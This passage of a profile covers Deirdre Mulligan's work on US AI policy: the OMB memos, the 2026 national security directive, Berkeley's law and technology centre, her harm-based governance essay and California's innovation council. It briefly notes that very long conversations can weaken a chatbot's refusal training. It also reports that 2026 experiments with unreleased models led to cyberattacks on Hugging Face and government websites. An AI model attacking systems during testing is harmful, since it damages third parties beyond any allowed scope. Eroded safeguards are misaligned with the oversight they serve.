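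| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and approved |
| Waivers | Report to OMB and publish a summary | Report to OMB and publish a summary |
| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Brookings presents the new memoranda as a continuation of earlier policy. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* emphasizes that the single category narrows the rules' focus. Both descriptions fit, because OMB kept most of the internal management rules and cut the protections that individuals would have noticed.

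Under M-25-21, an agency using the disability software would still have to assess it, test it, monitor it and offer appeals when appropriate. It would also have to describe any data on legally protected groups and watch for violations of civil rights law. But M-25-21 does not specifically require the agency to compare errors among older and younger applicants, which is how it would have found the gap in the example. The agency also would not have to tell a rejected applicant that software scored her application, so she could still appeal but might not know to question the score.

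OMB also shortened the list of presumed uses, dropping workplace surveillance, the timing of employees' tasks, and emotion detection. Police facial recognition stayed. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to an unlisted use that meets the general definition, but nobody has to justify leaving it out.

### The replacement rules in practice

The new deadline gave agencies 16 months more than M-24-10 had, but some still were not ready. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what steps they had taken. The Labor Department, the State Department, NASA and several others had met the requirements. A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline entirely, and the Homeland Security and Justice departments were among those behind. Their delay matters more than most because both use facial recognition in law enforcement.

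Some agencies had reclassified their AI uses instead. This can be a legitimate correction, but it also removes the safeguards. An earlier FedScoop survey found that agencies differed in how carefully they decided which uses were high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under the 2024 wording, a tool that significantly influenced hiring would have been presumed to affect rights, and a chief AI officer would have had to justify exempting it.

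Staffing is another problem. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found the agency still needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses. OMB's deadline for large agencies to convene such boards had passed in July 2025. In October 2026, Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an Agriculture Department technology official thought staff cuts had made human oversight unworkable. OMB still requires appropriate human oversight of high-impact uses. Mulligan's argument that safeguards depend on having enough skilled people applies to both the old rules and the new ones.

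### The June 2026 directives

NSM-25 remained in place for more than 16 months after Trump revoked the order that had called for it. He rescinded it and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, buy from several vendors and make sure no company could switch off a system the military relied on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called this a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Trump also signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026.

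In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that NSPM-11 contained no replacement for the 2024 framework's prohibited uses, high-impact category or minimum safeguards. EPIC also worried that the memorandum referred to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, when the Constitution protects noncitizens in the United States too.

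NSPM-11 forbids security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, though the surveillance ban adds little because unlawful surveillance is already illegal. Trump also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, and asked that it follow M-25-21 where appropriate. That could restore duties such as testing and impact assessment, but it would not by itself bring back the 2024 bans, because M-25-21 lists no forbidden uses.

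## Return to Berkeley and the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology

Mulligan had left government and returned to Berkeley by the time the Trump administration rewrote the federal AI rules. She is a professor in the School of Information and one of the many faculty directors of BCLT, which is part of the law school. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech research center at Columbia University, lists her as a co-organizer of Berkeley's Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group and as an adviser to two policy programs, the CITRIS Policy Lab and the AI Policy Hub.

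The hub offers one-year fellowships to Berkeley graduate students whose AI research can inform policy, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy*. This fits Mulligan's advice while in office that technologists should spend time in government. She is also listed as a contributor to *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025), which is about involving people outside the development team in designing the AI that governments use. She and Bamberger had called for the same kind of public involvement in a 2019 article.

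### How BCLT works

BCLT's 2022–23 annual bulletin lists 18 academic directors, all full-time faculty, whereas most research centers have one. The directors include Bamberger, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson and Jennifer Urban, who also chaired California's privacy regulator at the time. With so many directors working on such different subjects, Mulligan's opinions can't be taken as the center's. The bulletin lists her as a professor in the School of Information and the School of Law, but more recent biographies mention only the School of Information.

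The center's main work is teaching and training. In 2022–23 Berkeley's law school offered more than 50 classes on technology and intellectual property, and more than 40 practicing lawyers helped teach them. The center also runs conferences, including a privacy forum for company lawyers, regulators, advocates and academics that drew over 650 registrations one year. Its online platform gives lawyers free access to more than 100 training programs, which count toward their required continuing education. The center's directors produced more than 100 publications in two years. These are the center's own figures, from a bulletin that also promoted it, and they predate Mulligan's return.

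BCLT already listed AI among the subjects of 19 classes on information technology, alongside blockchain, social media and computer crime. The law school has since added a certificate in AI law and regulation for students taking its LL.M., a master's degree in law. The National Jurist's *Berkeley Law expands AI law and regulation LL.M. certificate offerings* describes new courses on biotechnology, business and entrepreneurship, with topics such as patents on AI-assisted inventions and accountability for diagnostic algorithms. The certificate belongs to the law school as a whole, though Chris Hoofnagle, another BCLT director, has helped promote it.

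BCLT receives no tax or tuition money and depends on sponsors. Peter Menell and Robert Merges, two law professors, raised its early funds with help from Ray Ocampo, then a senior executive at Oracle, who later became the center's first executive director. In the bulletin, BCLT thanks its sponsors for making the free training possible. It also tells companies that success requires understanding existing regulations and how public policy might change them.

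A center that studies technology law with sponsors' money has a conflict of interest to manage. The directors are full-time professors, so their jobs presumably don't depend on any sponsor. The choice of conferences and training topics is more open to sponsors' influence, because sponsors pay for those programs.

### Starting from the harm

Mulligan set out her current thinking most fully in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, a Knight Institute essay she wrote with Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang. It cites sources from as late as February 2026. They distinguish harms, which are bad effects that have happened, from hazards, which make future harm more likely. They think AI policy has come to focus too much on hazards, particularly those that engineers can find inside a model.

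They describe the usual method as naming a dangerous capability, working out how it might lead to harm, and then restricting the model. They want policymakers to start with a harm instead, map the people, organizations and software that together produce it, and only then decide who should change what.

They use Hurricane Katrina as a comparison. After the levees broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. A city that only strengthens its levees could still lose many people in the next flood.

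Their more direct example is chatbots. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but very long conversations, which do occur, can weaken that training. Terms of service that forbid misuse don't solve this. They think AI developers should meet a standard similar to the one for carmakers, who have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where a contract prohibits it.

They also object to leaving the work to the companies. They borrow a test from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who judge anyone doing a regulatory task by their independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. An AI company usually has the operational capacity and much of the expertise. It has little independence when it checks its own product, and it represents its owners and customers rather than everyone the product affects. Another reason for doubt,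 from Bamberger's earlier research, is that companies tend to fit new duties into their existing routines and so filter out the information a regulator most wants.

Government testers still have this problem to some extent. When the US and British AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they relied mainly on existing industry-standard benchmarks. The paper calls model testing necessary but argues that it has crowded out everything else.

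### Her verdict on the policies of two administrations

The essay is also the closest Mulligan has come to a considered judgment of the administration she served in, and it is less uniformly favorable than her 2024 speech. She and her co-authors describe some policies as focused on models, including the executive order's reporting requirements for powerful models and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They prefer OMB's 2024 rules because those required agencies to assess each use of AI in its setting. They also credit the administration with recruiting over 250 people with AI-related skills and with opening the AI Safety Institute's work to outsiders.

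They are surprisingly mild about the Trump administration, writing that OMB "reissued" the Biden-era guidance and that its requirements on agencies were "left intact". They are right about the basic structure, but the 2025 memorandum dropped or weakened several protections for individuals, including one the essay praises, the duty to consult affected communities.

### Intimate images as a test case

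Mulligan, Marda and Wang test their method on sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Some are real photographs and some are AI fakes of real women. They find at least three places to act, whereas a policymaker who looked only at models would ask developers to block such outputs.

The first is the training data, which may contain real images of this kind. A model developer could remove them, but the company that assembles the dataset is better placed to do so, because filtering it once protects every model trained on it. That company probably isn't expert in recognizing abuse. Organizations such as StopNCII, which works with victims and keeps a database for identifying these images, can provide expertise and independence.

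The developer is the right one to act at the next stage, the model's output, because it controls the filters, but it still needs outsiders to help define abuse and audit the results. Finally, the images circulate. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to set up a process for removing them when a victim gives notice. Payment companies can cut off sites that profit from the images, and search engines can delist copies.

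Many of these steps resulted from a White House call to action that OSTP director Arati Prabhakar and Jennifer Klein issued in May 2024. Mulligan doesn't describe having a role in it.

The example shows well why several kinds of organization need to act, but it is weaker as proof that the method works. The paper lists commitments and laws but gives no figures on whether fewer people have become victims, which is the result that matters by its own standard.

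### Harm before anyone deploys the system

One of the essay's four recommendations is that organizations deploying AI should assess the risks of their own specific uses and not have to consider every risk the technology might pose. This is sensible for a hospital that buys a transcription tool, but it doesn't help much if the damage occurs while the developer is still testing the model.

That happened repeatedly in 2026. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed company experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were unreleased, so there was no outside deployer to assess anything. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want legal safeguards for research, development and testing. They were not replying to Mulligan, but their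 cases are the best objection to her emphasis on deployed systems.

I think the objection defeats the recommendation as worded, but not the method.

A laboratory is also a workplace with staff, network connections and supervisors. An investigator who began with the attacked website would ask why a test system could reach it, who was watching and who could stop the run. Those questions are about more than the model, as Mulligan and her co-authors would want. But the developer has to be responsible for answering them, and the essay's division of labor would need to make that explicit.

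Scale is another difficulty. If 500 clinics use the same model with the same fault, asking each clinic to find it is wasteful when the developer could fix it once. The paper applies this reasoning to training data, where it favors filtering at the source. It also calls for shared testing facilities, which would spare small organizations some of the work. Starting from known harms also works best when there are already victims and specialists to consult, and it offers less guidance on a harm that has never happened.

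The essay's case against self-regulation has held up better. In late September 2026, President Trump held a ceremonial signing of a voluntary safety pact with AI companies. According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), the 308-word agreement calls for advanced AI labs to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". An internal team may have expertise, but it fails Abbott and Snidal's test of independence.

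However, the essay gives little detail on who should pay the outside experts. It mentions philanthropy, public money and some earlier proposals for lasting funding. It also cites research suggesting that public auditing of advanced AI could require hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. If the companies paid the auditors directly, the auditors could lose some of the independence that justified hiring outsiders.

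### The California Innovation Council

Mulligan has also returned to advising a government. On December 16, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, launched the California Innovation Council to help the state develop and strengthen its technology policy. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025) lists 33 members in four working groups:

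| Working group | Members | Led by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child online safety and image-based abuse | 10 | Office of the First Partner, Jennifer Siebel Newsom |
| Government services | 7, including Mulligan | Government Operations Agency |
| Technology, economic development and workforce | 8 | The governor's business office and the labor agency |
| Technology fraud | 8 | Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency |

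The members include former US senator Laphonza Butler, as well as a vice president of the California Chamber of Commerce and a fraud prevention director from AARP, which represents older Americans. The Mozilla Foundation hosted their first meeting, in San Francisco.

The council is advisory. Newsom's announcement gives it no power to make rules, approve purchases or spend money, and state bodies lead all four groups. The announcement also sets no deadlines and requires no reports, so it provides little basis for judging the council's work.

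Newsom launched a separate Emerging Technology Accelerator on the same day, through which outside organizations will help the state design, build and evaluate digital services. Its partners include UC Berkeley, the Mozilla Foundation and other institutes and companies connected with members of Mulligan's group. Of the seven members, only Tara McGuinness of New America, a think tank, comes from an institution with no part in the accelerator. The overlap gives the group practical knowledge, but it also means that the people advising California on modernizing its services often work for institutions that are helping to do it. Nobody in the group is listed as representing the residents who use those services, which would be a weakness by the standards of Mulligan's own essay.

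The announcement of the state's new advisers also introduced Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees that draws on 11 models. More than 20 departments had already helped to develop and test it. Poppy doesn't use Californians' personally identifiable information, which removes one serious risk, but an employee could still rely on a wrong answer when dealing with a resident.

Newsom had also told agencies in 2023 to streamline procurement so that they could try generative AI quickly. Mulligan's work with Bamberger suggests her group might ask whether a faster process could let an agency run a small trial and discover a product's hidden settings before it commits to a contract, or could remove the only stage at which anyone had to ask about those settings.
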